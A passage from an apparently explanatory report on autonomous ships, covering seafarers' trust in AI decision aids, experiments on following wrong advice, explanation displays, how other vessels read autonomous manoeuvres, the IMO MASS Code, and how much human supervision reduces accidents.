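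*Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (Jirak and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey from Antwerp that reached more people but asked less of them. It ran from December 2025 to mid-April 2026 and was aimed at professional seafarers and nautical students. Of the 166 people who opened the survey, 66 completed it. About half were captains or officers of the watch, and about half had more than six years at sea. The 100 who dropped out may have been less interested in the subject or less patient with it, so those who finished may not be typical.

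Each respondent imagined being a master who reaches the bridge after the officer on watch has called too late. They looked at still pictures of the chart and traffic, and wrote down what worried them and what they would do. Then they saw the same pictures with output from a "maritime assistant", which gave a decision and scores for how much rudder and speed had mattered to that decision. The researchers had made up this output, so respondents were not judging a working system. The first scenario was a clear-cut encounter, and the second was an ambiguous one with four other vessels, a fishing boat and a buoy close by.

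Trust in the assistant was moderate and did not differ significantly between the two scenarios. Respondents generally disagreed that the assistant was deceptive or suspicious, but were neutral on whether they could rely on it. Neither age nor sea experience made a significant difference to trust.

Their answers about the explanations were harder to interpret. Eight statements covered topics such as whether the output was difficult to understand, whether it distracted them and whether they would follow it. A statistical analysis found that the statements measured three different things, which is a good reason not to combine them into a single score for explanation quality.

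Respondents tended to disagree that they had changed their intentions after seeing the assistant, with a median answer of 2 on a scale of 1 to 5. They had little reason to change their minds, because the assistant was never wrong and their own assessments mostly matched the expected ones. Their answers therefore don't establish that they were judging independently, and the survey can't show what they would have done if a confident explanation had accompanied a bad recommendation.

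### What the seafarers feared

In their written comments, respondents worried that the officer of the watch "would stop thinking by himself", and that junior officers would no longer learn to judge traffic. Others mentioned failed sensors, jammed or faked GPS signals, and encounters in which a ship has to avoid several others in turn. Some expected more distraction and alarms on the bridge.

Many of these risks are the downside of a benefit that respondents also described. One wrote that the assistant would give young officers confidence in making the safest decision. That confidence is dangerous if the decision is wrong. Jirak and colleagues similarly point out that an assistant is more credible when it visibly follows the COLREGs, but faulty input can still lead it to give wrong advice that complies with the rules.

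For example, suppose a sensor fault gives the wrong heading for another ship, so that a crossing looks like a head-on meeting. The screen might then display the explanation that the turn complies with Rule 14. This would accurately describe how the software chose the turn, and an officer who checked the rule would find it correctly applied to the encounter on the screen. The officer would discover the mistake only by checking the real ship by camera or radar. The Royal Majesty's officers had a similar problem when they checked one GPS position against another.

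The fear about junior officers is that skill will be lost gradually between generations, which also worried Bainbridge. An explanation might teach a junior officer how to read an encounter, or the officer might rely on it instead of learning. Respondents suggested both, and a one-time survey can't show which is more likely.

### Accepting good plans and rejecting bad ones

Calibrated reliance means relying on the machine when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Over-reliance is accepting its bad plans, and under-reliance is rejecting its good ones. Let *R* be the share of the machine's plans that are good, *a* the share of good plans that the supervisor accepts, and *b* the share of bad plans that the supervisor accepts. Then:

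share of correct decisions = *R* × *a* + (1 − *R*) × (1 − *b*)

If 99% of the plans are good, a supervisor who accepts everything is correct 99% of the time. A supervisor who stops 80% of the bad plans but also overrides 5% of the good ones is correct only about 95% of the time. Most people would prefer the second supervisor, because a needless override often causes no more than a detour, while a bad plan may sink a ship. A single accuracy score counts both errors equally, so experimenters need to report *a* and *b* separately.

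Needless overrides aren't harmless either, as two of the seven deck officers in the Norwegian test of proposed detours showed.

To measure *b*, researchers have to include cases where the machine is wrong. The Norwegian test did this, but every officer saw the same kind of display. *Investigating the Impact of Seafarer Training in the Autonomous Shipping Era* (2025), from Newcastle University, examined how well 60 seafarers recognised and diagnosed the failure of an advanced autopilot in a full bridge simulator. It compared seafarers by training and rank but did not compare displays.

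In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) both made the machine err and varied what people knew about it. Psychology students, working on their own computers, each steered a ship on a simple display and had to avoid one other vessel. Sixteen seconds into each run, an aid called Caskade advised turning left, turning right or not turning. The student then had eight seconds to pause the run and choose a manoeuvre. A score at the end of each run combined the distance between the ships, route efficiency and compliance with the collision regulations.

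In the first experiment, 72 students did 40 runs each, 32 of which needed a turn. The aid gave the wrong direction in four of those 32. The students knew in advance that the aid was imperfect and which three factors it considered. They followed correct advice to turn left, against the usual rule, 61% of the time, compared with 48% in an earlier study, where a previous version of the aid ignored the collision regulations. Pharmer and colleagues attribute the rise to students knowing that the new version took the regulations into account.

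That may be so, but the aid had also changed between the two studies, and the article elsewhere gives the earlier figure as 63%, which would mean there was no gain. Students followed 72% of the correct advice to turn and 68% of the wrong advice. The second figure was an improvement on the 85% in the earlier study, but knowing what the aid considered hardly helped students tell when it was mistaken.

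The second experiment tested a live display. The aid was now wrong in 8 of the 32 runs that needed a turn. Half of the 56 students saw each recommendation with a percentage showing the aid's confidence in it, and the other half saw only the recommendation.

| | Correct advice followed (*a*) | Wrong advice followed (*b*) | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence shown | 76.2% | 60.6% | 67% |
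| Confidence not shown | 74.5% | 51.3% | 68% |
| Following every recommendation | 100% | 100% | 75% |

*The first two columns for the two groups are from Pharmer and colleagues. The rest follows from the formula above, with R = 0.75.*

The confidence figure did not help students reject bad advice. Those who saw it followed slightly more of the wrong recommendations, though the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.27). Both groups would have scored better in the experiment if they had always followed the aid's recommendations.

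One likely reason is that the aid's displayed confidence fell by only about 10 percentage points between the easiest and hardest runs, while its accuracy fell by about 42. In the easiest runs the aid was always right but showed 75 to 80% confidence. In the hardest it was wrong 5 times out of 12 and showed 65 to 69%. A student who relied on the displayed confidence would have trusted the aid too little in the easiest runs and too much in the hardest.

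Both groups of students also had information from a score shown after each run. They followed the aid less as the problems became harder, from 81% of the time in the easiest runs to 64% in the hardest. Officers at sea seldom get such prompt feedback, because a plan that passes too close to another ship usually ends without a collision and nobody scores it.

The experiment has serious limits as a guide to ships. The students were novices with one vessel to avoid and seconds to decide. It is also unclear how bad the wrong advice was. In the second experiment, students who followed it passed the other ship at an average distance of 56 to 58 pixels, while those who rejected it passed at about 21. An officer who cared mainly about distance might have judged the wrong advice to be good. The result still counts against the assumption that any extra information about the machine will improve how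 people rely on it.

Pharmer and colleagues also compared how much students said they trusted the aid with how often they followed it. The correlation was 0.45 in the first experiment, and 0.59 and 0.67 in the two groups of the second. Squaring these figures shows that trust accounted for between 20% and 45% of the variation in how often students followed the aid. The trust ratings from Antwerp are therefore a weak guide to how those seafarers would behave on watch.

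Raising trust is a doubtful aim for oversight, because more trust helps a supervisor only if the system is trustworthy. *Decision Transparency for Enhanced Human-Machine Collaboration for Autonomous Ships* (Madsen, Brandsæter and Aarset, 2023) describes building users' trust and confidence as one of the main challenges for autonomous ships. That may well be true for an owner trying to introduce the technology.

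### Results from other control rooms

Studies outside shipping are more favourable, with an important exception. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviews 17 experiments, more than half of them military and none from merchant shipping. In six, people responded to proposals from an automated system, such as which unmanned vehicle to send on a task. One of these found that transparency led people to accept more good proposals and reject more bad ones. A similar experiment found that it led to a higher share of correct responses.

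The military interfaces differed from the students' displays, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. They gave people reasons or predicted outcomes to compare with what they knew about the vehicles and the task. A confidence figure of 68% gives a supervisor nothing to check, but if the display reads "turning to pass behind the ferry", an officer can look at the camera and see whether there is a ferry.

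The review also cautions that 12 of the 17 experiments used participants who were not experts in the work, often university students. Sample sizes ranged from 10 to 176.

*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* is more relevant to professional supervisors because its three simulator experiments used licensed nuclear operators. In the first two, operators performed better when displays showed what the automation was doing to individual pieces of equipment. The benefit disappeared in the third, where the automation carried out whole procedures and had dedicated displays.

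According to the 2022 review, the displays in the third experiment showed the software's current and past activities in considerable detail. Operators with those displays noticed fewer deviations in the plant and checked system information less often. The review doesn't establish why, but one plausible reason is that watching the automation left them less time to watch the plant.

A system that plans and carries out an entire sea passage is closer to the automation in the third experiment than to that in the first two. The comparison has limits, since a ship has to avoid other vessels, and nuclear plant operators watch hundreds of instruments that have no equivalent in a view of the sea. But it suggests that in control rooms ashore, a detailed window about the software could draw the operator's attention away from the camera and radar. Designers can reduce that risk by marking the planned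 path and the tracked vessels on the picture the operator already watches. In the first two nuclear experiments, some of the information about the automation likewise appeared next to the equipment it concerned.

The maritime evidence is strongest on understanding and weakest on errors:

| Study | Liking | Understanding | Detecting errors | Intervening in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van de Merwe and colleagues (2024) | Not a main measure | Situation awareness | Not a main measure | Time to comprehend only |
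| Madsen and colleagues (2025) | Satisfaction and preferred layers | SAGAT questions | No separate result | A tendency to be passive |
| Jose and colleagues | Ratings | Officers' own ratings | No planted errors | Accept or decline, with pausing |
| Jirak and colleagues | Ratings of trust and explanations | Respondents' own ratings | The assistant was never wrong | Reported change of mind |
| Pharmer and colleagues | Ratings of trust | Not measured | Wrong advice followed or rejected | A choice within eight seconds |

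In the canal ferry experiment at NTNU, operators with decision support took over sooner, which is the clearest maritime evidence that a screen can help people act in time. The display was a warning to take control, so the result is little help in judging whether giving reasons improves oversight.

### Always on the screen, or only on request?

An operator can ask for an explanation only after suspecting that something needs explaining. This is the main argument for always displaying the marks on detected vessels and the time of the next planned turn. Without them, nothing would prompt the operator to ask when the software has missed a boat or is late to turn.

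The case for showing reasons all the time is weaker. Van de Merwe's navigators took longer to absorb them, and at least one of Jose's officers didn't need them in a simple encounter. Operators may also stop noticing a sentence that is always displayed and rarely contains anything unusual, as happened with the small letters on the Royal Majesty's receiver. Jose and colleagues suggest that officers could request explanations, though the four in their study disagreed about when explanations should appear.

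If officers have to ask for an explanation, those who most need one may never see it, because people who rely too heavily on the system are the least likely to question it. Operators with several ships would also have to find time to ask about each one. An officer who is already worried might have to request and read an explanation when taking control would be wiser.

Zhang and colleagues propose that the system should decide what to explain and when. It would estimate the operator's state in real time and adjust the display to reduce mental load and speed up takeovers. Their review lists brain activity measurements among the tools for assessing operators. The idea is attractive in principle, since a tired operator with four ships and an alert operator with one need different things from the display.

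The adaptive display remains a proposal, and it could fail in ways that a fixed display can't. The system might misclassify a bored operator as calm and remove information from someone who has stopped paying attention. When an explanation is missing, the operator would have to work out whether there is nothing to explain or whether the software has hidden it because it classified them as too busy to read it. The display would in effect have modes, and crews have already had trouble with autopilot modes.

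Adapting the display to the traffic would be simpler and easier to learn. For instance, if at least five minutes remain before a planned turn, the screen could automatically show the reasons for it when several ships influenced the turn or when two plans scored almost equally. With less than five minutes left, it would show only the plan, the dangerous vessel and a countdown.

Such a rule fits van de Merwe's finding that transparency preserved comprehension in complex traffic but showing the reasoning took extra time. The five-minute figure is an illustration, and the right threshold would depend on the ship and the operator's other duties. A test would also need to include some bad plans, because a display that officers like and find clear could still make them slower to object to them.

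The timing of explanations could also matter for training junior officers. The Antwerp respondents had to write down their own assessment before they saw the assistant's. A company could use the same order on quiet passages, though not when an officer has only three minutes left before the last safe turn. The system would hide its reasons until the officer had said what the ship should do and why. This would give junior officers some practice in judging traffic and show the company how often they disagree with the software.

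## How can other ships tell what an autonomous vessel will do?

Officers on other ships can't see the supervisor's screen. In the crossing encounter, the autonomous ship heading north has to give way, and the officer of the westbound ship has to keep course and speed while waiting to see whether it does. That officer has no label showing that a turn is due when the ships are 3 miles apart. Zhang and colleagues point out that opaque AI is hard to predict for nearby seafarers as well as for remote operators.

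### How crews read one another

Officers learn most from how another ship moves. At night they can see which way it is pointing, because every ship carries a green light on its starboard side and a red one on its port side. If a red light replaces the green one, the ship has turned. Two red lights, one above the other, mean that a ship is "not under command" and can't manoeuvre as the rules require. By day it hoists two black balls instead. One short blast on the horn means "I am altering my course to starboard", and at least five mean that an officer is unsure what the other ship is doing.

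AIS adds a ship's name and a status, such as "at anchor". An officer enters the status by hand and may forget to change it. Two officers can agree over VHF how to pass, provided each is talking to the right ship.

Crews also rely on local habits. The ferry Stena Carisma crossed between Sweden and Denmark at over 30 knots. In *Safety of autonomous shipping*, Porathe (2019) recalls one of its officers saying that the crew kept out of everyone's way because the ship was so fast and manoeuvrable. Ferries between Helsingborg and Helsingør also keep clear in most situations. An autonomous ferry that followed the rules exactly would hold its course in some encounters where local crews expect it to yield.

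### One bold turn or nine small ones

Under Rule 8 of the COLREGs, a change of course or speed to avoid a collision should, if circumstances allow, be large enough to be "readily apparent" to another ship watching by eye or on radar. The rule, quoted in *Spatial-temporal recurrent reinforcement learning for autonomous ships* (2022), also advises against a succession of small alterations.

Software can easily produce such a succession of small turns. Suppose a planner assigns each course change a penalty equal to the square of its angle in degrees. One turn of 45 degrees has a penalty of 45² = 2,025, while nine turns of 5 degrees have a total penalty of 9 × 5² = 225. The small turns are also gentler on the cargo and the engine, but they are harder for the officer of the other ship to notice.

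Suppose the autonomous ship in the crossing encounter starts to give way at 3 miles, either with one turn of 45 degrees or with a turn of 5 degrees every minute until it has turned 45. The table shows what a perfect radar on the westbound ship would calculate if each turn were instantaneous. "Ahead" means the autonomous ship would cross the westbound ship's bow, and "behind" means it would pass astern.

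| Minutes since first turn | CPA after one 45° turn | Total of small turns | CPA after small turns | Distance apart with small turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.93 miles behind | 5° | 0.33 miles ahead | 3.0 miles |
| 2 | 0.93 miles behind | 15° | 0.05 miles ahead | 2.5 miles |
| 4 | 0.93 miles behind | 25° | 0.17 miles behind | 1.9 miles |
| 6 | 0.93 miles behind | 35° | 0.33 miles behind | 1.4 miles |
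| 8 | 0.93 miles behind | 45° | 0.41 miles behind | 0.8 miles |

The CPA was half a mile before the first turn. Small turns shrink it almost to zero, so for several minutes the give-way ship appears to be steering for a collision. Starting the small turns earlier would leave more room, but the CPA would still have to pass through zero, because the ship is changing from passing ahead to passing behind. A single large turn gets the ship past that stage in a minute or so.

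Small turns are even harder to read on a real radar, which needs a period of steady movement to work out another ship's course. If that takes three minutes and the other ship makes one turn, the officer has a reliable new course for it while the ships are still 2.1 miles apart. If it makes small turns instead, it doesn't hold a steady course for three minutes until after the ships have passed each other.

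The lights also show a single turn sooner than a series of small ones. After the single turn, the officer sees the red light replace the green within about two minutes, when the ships are 2.4 miles apart. With small turns, this takes about seven and a half minutes, and the ships are then 0.9 miles apart.

Slowing down is also hard for other ships to interpret. Rule 8 allows it, including to gain time to assess the situation (*Risk-based implementation of COLREGs for autonomous surface vessels using deep reinforcement learning*, 2021). If the autonomous ship could halve its speed at once, it would pass about half a mile behind the other ship instead of half a mile ahead. The other ship's radar would show nearly the same CPA as before, and the officer on board would still see a green light.

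### Predictable motion and legible motion

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) draws a distinction that is useful for this problem. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who already knows the robot's goal would expect, and legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can quickly infer it from the motion. The paper's experiments supported the prediction that the two can conflict.

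*Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) measures legibility as the probability that an observer assigns to the robot's real goal after seeing the motion so far, with more credit for early recognition. For a ship that is in fact giving way, Bayes' rule gives:

P(giving way | turn) = P(turn | giving way) × P(giving way) / P(turn)

Suppose the westbound officer initially thinks the other ship is equally likely to give way or carry on along its route. In the officer's experience, 20% of ships that are giving way begin with a 5-degree turn, as do 10% of ships that are only following their route. Seeing such a turn raises the probability that the ship is giving way to 67%. If 20% of ships giving way begin with a 45-degree turn and only 0.2% of the others do, seeing that turn raises it to 99%. An officer who is only 67% sure may reasonably start a manoeuvre, and the autonomous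 ship's plan would then be based on a wrong prediction of what the officer's ship will do.

Predictability and legibility conflict if the autonomous ship acts earlier. At 6 miles, a 20-degree turn is enough to pass 0.8 miles behind. This turn is predictable because an officer who knew the plan would find it sensible, but one who didn't might think the ship was rounding a headland. A 60-degree turn would be more legible, but larger than anyone would expect. Porathe has a similar concern about software that tracks traffic at very long range. Such software might turn the ship to avoid a close encounter long before a human navigator saw one coming, and a nearby officer might not understand why.

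Too much exaggeration, however, can confuse observers. In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) limited how far a robot could depart from the expected path. Novice observers recognised the robot's goal better when it exaggerated its motion within that limit, but beyond it they found the motion confusing and became less confident that they knew the goal. A ship that turned 120 degrees to pass behind another would make clear that it was not going to cross the other's bow, but the other ship's officer might suspect a steering failure or a person overboard.

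These experiments used robots and novices. Officers at sea share rules that limit what a ship is likely to do, which should make its movements easier to predict. But they may be watching from miles away, and from several ships at once. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) treats the information available to each observer as part of the planning problem. A turn that is obvious to officers on the westbound ship could look like the start of a new crossing encounter to those on a third ship farther east.

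### Planners that make their turns obvious

*Hybrid Collision Avoidance for ASVs Compliant with COLREGs Rules 8 and 13-17* (2019) notes that the COLREGs were written for human operators and that their requirement for readily observable manoeuvres is qualitative. A programmer has to turn that requirement into numbers. The simulation-based planner with 52 candidate paths does this crudely, because its smallest course change is 15 degrees.

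Thyri and Breivik (2022), in *Collision avoidance for ASVs through trajectory planning*, developed a more deliberate method. Their planner normally penalises acceleration and deviation from a reference path. When the vessel has to give way, the planner lowers both penalties for a limited period, so the vessel is more likely to manoeuvre during that period than outside it. The designer controls the timing and size of the turn by choosing when the period begins, how long it lasts and how far the penalties fall. Separate hard limits keep the vessel out of a zone around the other ship, which is shaped to make the vessel pass on the correct side.

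The planner complied with Rule 8 in all the simulations, which included open water and confined areas with several moving vessels. This is good evidence that a designer can program large, early turns, but simulating vessels can't show whether officers recognise those turns sooner. To test that, researchers could show officers the same encounter with different planners and record when they could say what the other ship was doing.

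### A purple light

Crews can't tell from another ship's movements who or what is navigating it. Porathe suggests that ships in autonomous mode show a purple all-round light on the mast at night, a colour with no other use at sea, and that an "A" appear beside their symbol on electronic charts or radar screens. He argues that crews can learn how autonomous ships behave if those ships always follow the COLREGs, whereas with conventional ships crews have to allow for misunderstandings and violations.

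He also sees a weakness in this argument. Different rules apply in restricted visibility, and no rule defines how thick the fog must be. If a ship's sensor system classifies the visibility differently from a nearby officer, both vessels may follow the rules and still make moves that are unexpected on the other side.

Nearby crews would also learn little from the light about what the ship will do in the next few minutes. In the crossing encounter, it would look the same whether the software was about to turn the ship or had failed to detect the other vessel. A ship may also change mode several times on a voyage, and if the light wrongly stayed on after an officer took control, nearby crews would share the mode confusion that previously affected only the ship's own crew.

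### Sharing the route

In route exchange, a ship transmits its next waypoints and expected arrival times, and other ships display the route on their charts. AIS can carry short messages of this kind, and its planned successor, the VHF Data Exchange System (VDES), can carry much more data. Porathe argues that sharing intended routes could keep ships from getting close enough to need the collision rules. Zhang and colleagues recommend standard ways of sharing routes and intentions, including over VDES.

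Officers judge the risk of collision by assuming that the other ship will keep its present course. Porathe points out that this assumption can be wrong when they don't know the other ship's intentions. Suppose the westbound ship in the crossing encounter is due to turn north at a waypoint in 12 minutes. The two ships would then sail parallel courses 2.2 miles apart, and neither would need to avoid the other. If the autonomous ship received this route, it could wait, but it should still be ready to turn at 3 miles in case the other ship misses its waypoint.

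Collision-avoidance manoeuvres are harder to share than routes. The simulation-based planner reconsiders its decision every five seconds. If it transmitted every change, the line on other ships' charts could jump about, but if it transmitted only occasionally, the line could be out of date. Ships could also react to each other's plans. If the westbound ship's officer saw that the autonomous ship's planned path went behind the westbound ship, the officer might slow down to help, which would bring the westbound ship closer to that path.

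Many small boats would not share their routes, since they don't even carry AIS. Officers used to seeing a route beside every large ship might pay less attention to vessels without one. A false or mistyped route would be worse than none, because it would give officers a specific reason not to worry about that ship.

### Negotiation between planners

Two ships could go further and agree on a manoeuvre. When a ship's system detected a risk of collision, it would identify the applicable rule, list safe manoeuvres, warn its own officer and contact the other ship's system. The officers, or eventually the two planners, would then agree on what each ship will do.

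An agreement between two ships is dangerous if the last confirmation gets lost, because one ship may carry out the plan while the other reverts to the standard rule. Different manufacturers' systems may also interpret a message differently, as the Royal Majesty's GPS receiver and autopilot did. A third ship outside the agreement will act as if the others are following the COLREGs. Porathe leaves open whether machines should negotiate each encounter, but he thinks that as long as people navigate some ships, all ships will need a small set of common rules that everyone understands.

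Planners can also coordinate without sending messages. *Interaction-Aware Sampling-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Surface Vessels in Urban Waterways* (Trevisan, Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues, 2026) presents a planner for Amsterdam's canals that needs only the other vessels' positions and velocities. It estimates where each vessel is heading, assuming constant velocity, and then simulates many combinations of movements for all of them. It uses these simulations to plan its own vessel's path together with the paths it predicts the others will take in response. The vessel carries out only the first step before the planner runs again.

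In 780 simulated runs with two or four vessels, every vessel reached its goal without a collision or a deadlock. The planner did better than a version that did not account for how vessels respond to each other. Two small prototypes, replanning ten times a second, then resolved 20 head-on and crossing encounters outdoors without breaking the rules.

Because the two prototypes ran the same kind of software, each had a good model of the other. A tourist in a hired boat may respond quite differently. Trevisan and colleagues also designed the planner to drop a plan to cross first as soon as it is clear that the vessel should yield. This helps prevent collisions, but a person watching the vessel would see it start to cross and then yield.

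*Active Learning-augmented Intention-aware Obstacle Avoidance of Autonomous Surface Vehicles in High-traffic Waters* (2024) describes a planner for situations where it is unclear on which side another vessel intends to pass. The planner chooses movements that should help to reveal the answer while still avoiding a collision. This makes sense when both vessels can respond quickly. On a large ship, a small exploratory turn could be the kind of ambiguous alteration that Rule 8 warns against, and a ship that has to stand on shouldn't make one.

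### Who answers the radio?

Officers often resolve an unclear encounter by talking over the radio, and three of the four officers in Jose and colleagues' study wanted to do this. Shore stations also use the radio to direct traffic. According to figures that Porathe cites, the traffic centre at Brevik, on the Yara Birkeland's route, asked ships to change their planned route 623 times in 2015.

A remote operator can answer these calls through the ship's own radio. The other officer may not realise that the speaker is ashore or is supervising several vessels. If the operator answers for the wrong vessel, both may wrongly believe they have an agreement.

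An agreement made by radio can fail if it isn't entered into the ship's planning software. Suppose an autonomous ship meets another ship head-on, and its remote operator agrees to pass starboard to starboard, contrary to the usual rule, but doesn't change the planner's settings. The planner still penalises a starboard-to-starboard passing, so it turns the ship to starboard, across the other ship's path. Anyone who makes agreements by radio therefore needs a quick way to enter them as constraints, and the system should confirm that it can comply before that person agrees.

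To speak for the ship without the operator, a system would have to understand accented speech through static, work out which ship "the vessel on my port bow" refers to, and recognise when a caller has misunderstood. Announcing a manoeuvre is much easier than discussing one. A ship could broadcast its name and position and say that it is turning to starboard, as well as sounding the horn. But a nearby officer who hears a fluent voice will probably reply, and may take the ship's silence as consent.

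### Displays for people in small boats

A kayaker has no radar, chart display or AIS receiver, and often no radio. A small passenger ferry in a canal might be able to send the kayaker a message only through a screen or a strip of lights on its hull. The display could show an arrow before the ferry turns, or a word such as "waiting".

Displaying words on a ship works only at short range. A person with normal eyesight can just make out letters that span a twelfth of a degree, so a word has to be about 15 centimetres high to be readable at 100 metres, and 2.7 metres high at 1 nautical mile. Displays might suit canal ferries, but cargo ships in open water would need another method.

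Time is also short in a canal. In the NTNU experiment, the ferry stopped when a boat doing 5 knots came within 40 metres, a distance the boat would cover in about 16 seconds. Other boats would also see any message meant for that boat. If the ferry had displayed "after you" to one boat, the skipper of another might have thought the message was for them. An arrow showing the ferry's next movement avoids this problem because it means the same thing to every observer.

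### What the MASS Code requires

The MASS Code doesn't call for a light, an AIS status or any other signal showing that a ship is in autonomous mode, or for ships to share their planned manoeuvres. It relies mainly on the COLREGs, so Rule 8 applies to an autonomous ship as it does to any other. One of the Code's objectives is for all ships, autonomous or not, to "safely coexist".

Several provisions come close to a duty to communicate. Under the IMO Code, a remote operator should be able to communicate through the ship and exchange timely information with third parties such as traffic services, ports, pilots and people in distress. The SOLAS provisions on working language, which generally make English the language for safety calls between bridges, should also apply to remote operators. After a security incident, the ship's systems should provide enough information to keep other ships safe.

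The clearest gap is that the Code doesn't mention notifying nearby ships when a ship enters a fallback state, although the ship should be able to notify its own crew and remote operators. If an autonomous ship stops in a traffic lane, the officer of the ship behind will at first see only a gradual loss of speed. The two red lights for "not under command" don't fit every case, because a ship deliberately holding position may still be able to manoeuvre.

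### Should an autonomous ship announce itself?

An officer who knows that nobody is on the other ship's bridge might call the ROC, avoid proposing an unusual passing arrangement, and leave more room in fog. Crews also can't learn from experience how autonomous ships behave unless they know which ships they have met were autonomous.

The same knowledge could tempt people to exploit an autonomous ship's cautious programming. A yacht skipper who knows that the ship will always slow down may cross its bow instead of giving way. If this works often enough, it becomes a local habit, just as it is for the Helsingborg ferries to yield. The danger then is that a skipper who is sure an autonomous ship will stop crosses in front of one that keeps its course and speed, as the rules require.

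Special lights carry another risk. Officers have learned that many of them mean "keep clear", so some would probably treat a purple light as a request for room, even though it would leave everyone's duties unchanged. That might do little harm in open water, but an officer who is supposed to stand on and instead turns away could spoil the manoeuvre the autonomous ship has already begun.

Signals would be more useful if they gave other crews information they could act on. The label "autonomous" doesn't show whether anyone is on the bridge. A message such as "cannot answer VHF" or "stopping, still able to steer" would give a nearby officer a reason to act differently. Such messages are also harder to exploit, since a ship would send them only when they applied, not throughout the voyage.

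## Can human supervision be counted on as a safeguard?

The officer of a nearby ship can see an autonomous vessel's mistake only once it affects the vessel's movements, and may then have little room to avoid a collision. A supervisor, a second computer or a fallback state has to catch the error before then. Regulators and researchers disagree about how much of this protection a person can provide.

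### What the person is there to do

Paragraph 8.7.2 of IMO's MASS Code says that a competent person should always be able to step in, and the Code's objectives include human oversight and control. The main argument for this duty is that designers can't foresee everything. Software can work exactly as they intended and still cause an accident because they assumed something false about the sea. A person on watch doesn't rely on those assumptions, and may recognise a half-sunk container even if the software was never trained on one.

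Frizell and Weir (2024), in *Perils of the Human Operator in Maritime Autonomous Systems*, agree that people are good at recognising strange objects and improvising, but think keeping a person on standby wastes those strengths. Their paper applies the automation scale for self-driving cars to warships. They reject Level 3, where the automation is in control and a person monitors it, except for short tasks. Like Bainbridge, they expect the automation to leave the hardest situations to the person, often at short notice. They also advise warship designers to avoid Level 4, the level claimed for the four Japanese ships, because battle damage could force someone who had not been monitoring to take over suddenly. On a cargo ship, fog or a failed sensor could also force a sudden takeover.

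That leaves two arrangements: the operator stays in control with help from software, or the software performs a complete task and nobody assumes that a person will step in when it fails. Frizell and Weir accept that such software will sometimes fail, and would judge it by its overall record compared with people's. Performing a complete task is a demanding condition. A collision avoidance system that can't answer the radio does only part of the job, so by their reasoning it should assist an officer rather than replace one.

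A ship that can't rely on rescue has to be able to protect itself. Under the Code, its safeguards should consist mainly of independent layers, including fallback states, with more layers where the risk is greater. For a fleet, Øie and colleagues recommend that a critical event on one ship should automatically put the others into a fallback state. The operator could then concentrate on the ship in trouble, but this would interrupt voyages that were going well. Frizell and Weir warn that if automatic recovery also fails, the person joins later, when the damage is greater, and knows less than if the system had alerted them at the start.

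Porathe would give people only the slower decisions and leave anything due in less than a minute to the software. Kvinnesland, Hoem and colleagues (2024) similarly say in *The Risk-Based Assessment Tool (RBAT) method description* that a person who waits for an alarm is best suited to cases with enough time to intervene. The clearest example of a slow decision is the master's approval of the voyage plan under the Code. A master can check tomorrow's route against the chart, consult a colleague and reject the route without putting anyone in danger. But a good route doesn't prevent a collision with a fishing boat that the software has failed to detect.

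### Errors that set off no alarm

Zhang and colleagues list five scenarios in which a ship and its remote operator face a hazard. In three, the ship's system detects the hazard, and the operator accepts the system's solution, rejects it, or has to find one because the system has none. In the fourth, only the operator detects the hazard, and in the fifth, neither does.

Much of the disagreement is about how often software misses hazards and how often operators notice the ones it misses. If software often misses hazards and operators usually notice them, removing the operator takes away a protection that nothing else provides. But if operators rarely notice them, the ship needs some other protection, with or without an operator.

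Øie and colleagues thought the two operators in their study could not feasibly monitor all three ships continuously. They also found that an alarm doesn't always make the operator's job manageable. For instance, the radar might pick up a weak echo in high seas and then lose it, leaving the operator to search a large area of rough water by camera. They considered a failure in carrying out a manoeuvre to be among the most critical failures. Such a failure comes after the software has detected the other ships and chosen a turn, so the operator has the least time and has to do the whole job from the beginning.

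How reliably people notice problems varies with the conditions. In the canal ferry experiment at NTNU, the share who acted in time ranged from none to all. How often software misses things is harder to measure, because a system's log can't include a boat it never detected. A company would have to compare the log with an independent record, such as notes from a human lookout or data from a separate set of sensors.

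There is still a good reason to combine people and software. Frizell and Weir point out that people mostly fail because their attention lapses, while software fails when a situation exceeds its capabilities. If these failures happen at different times, each can cover for the other.

### What catching nine errors in ten is worth

Suppose a fleet's navigation systems make 100 dangerous errors a year, and each one causes an accident unless a supervisor corrects it. A supervisor who corrects 9 in 10 would cut accidents from 100 to 10.

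The result depends on where the figure of 9 in 10 comes from. Suppose the company measured it by planting errors at random times during ordinary sailing, 90% of which took place in clear weather and 10% in fog. Supervisors caught 95% of the errors in clear weather but only 45% in fog, where they could see little on the cameras:

average catch rate = 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%

The software has trouble in fog too, so 70 of its 100 real errors happen there and only 30 in clear weather:

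errors missed = 30 × 5% + 70 × 55% = 40

The same supervisors, with an honestly measured catch rate of 90%, now prevent only 60 of the 100 accidents. This is because real errors cluster in conditions where supervisors also do badly, while the test spread errors evenly over the hours of sailing.

Interventions can also cause accidents. If supervisors override the system 500 times a year when nothing is wrong, and one in 100 of those overrides leads to an accident, they add five accidents a year.

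| Situation | Errors missed | Accidents caused by overrides | Total accidents | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No supervisor | 100 | 0 | 100 | None |
| Errors spread evenly over sailing time | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 times |
| Same, with needless overrides | 10 | 5 | 15 | 6.7 times |
| Errors mostly in fog | 40 | 0 | 40 | 2.5 times |
| Same, with needless overrides | 40 | 5 | 45 | 2.2 times |

Supervision helps less as the software improves. If the software made only 10 errors a year, again mostly in fog, supervisors would miss 4 and cause 5 accidents of their own. That makes 9 accidents, only one fewer than the fleet would have with no supervisor. With fewer than about eight errors a year, supervision would make the fleet slightly less safe. Operators might override better software less often, but they might also watch it less closely.

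All these figures are invented, but they show that a company would need to know how often supervisors catch errors in the conditions where the software makes them, how often supervisors intervene needlessly, and how many of those needless interventions end badly before claiming a tenfold improvement.

### How a ship gets approved

A flag state could look for such evidence when it approves a ship. IMO's approval process has five steps, which may overlap:

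| Step | What the company does | Where human oversight comes in |
|---|---|---|
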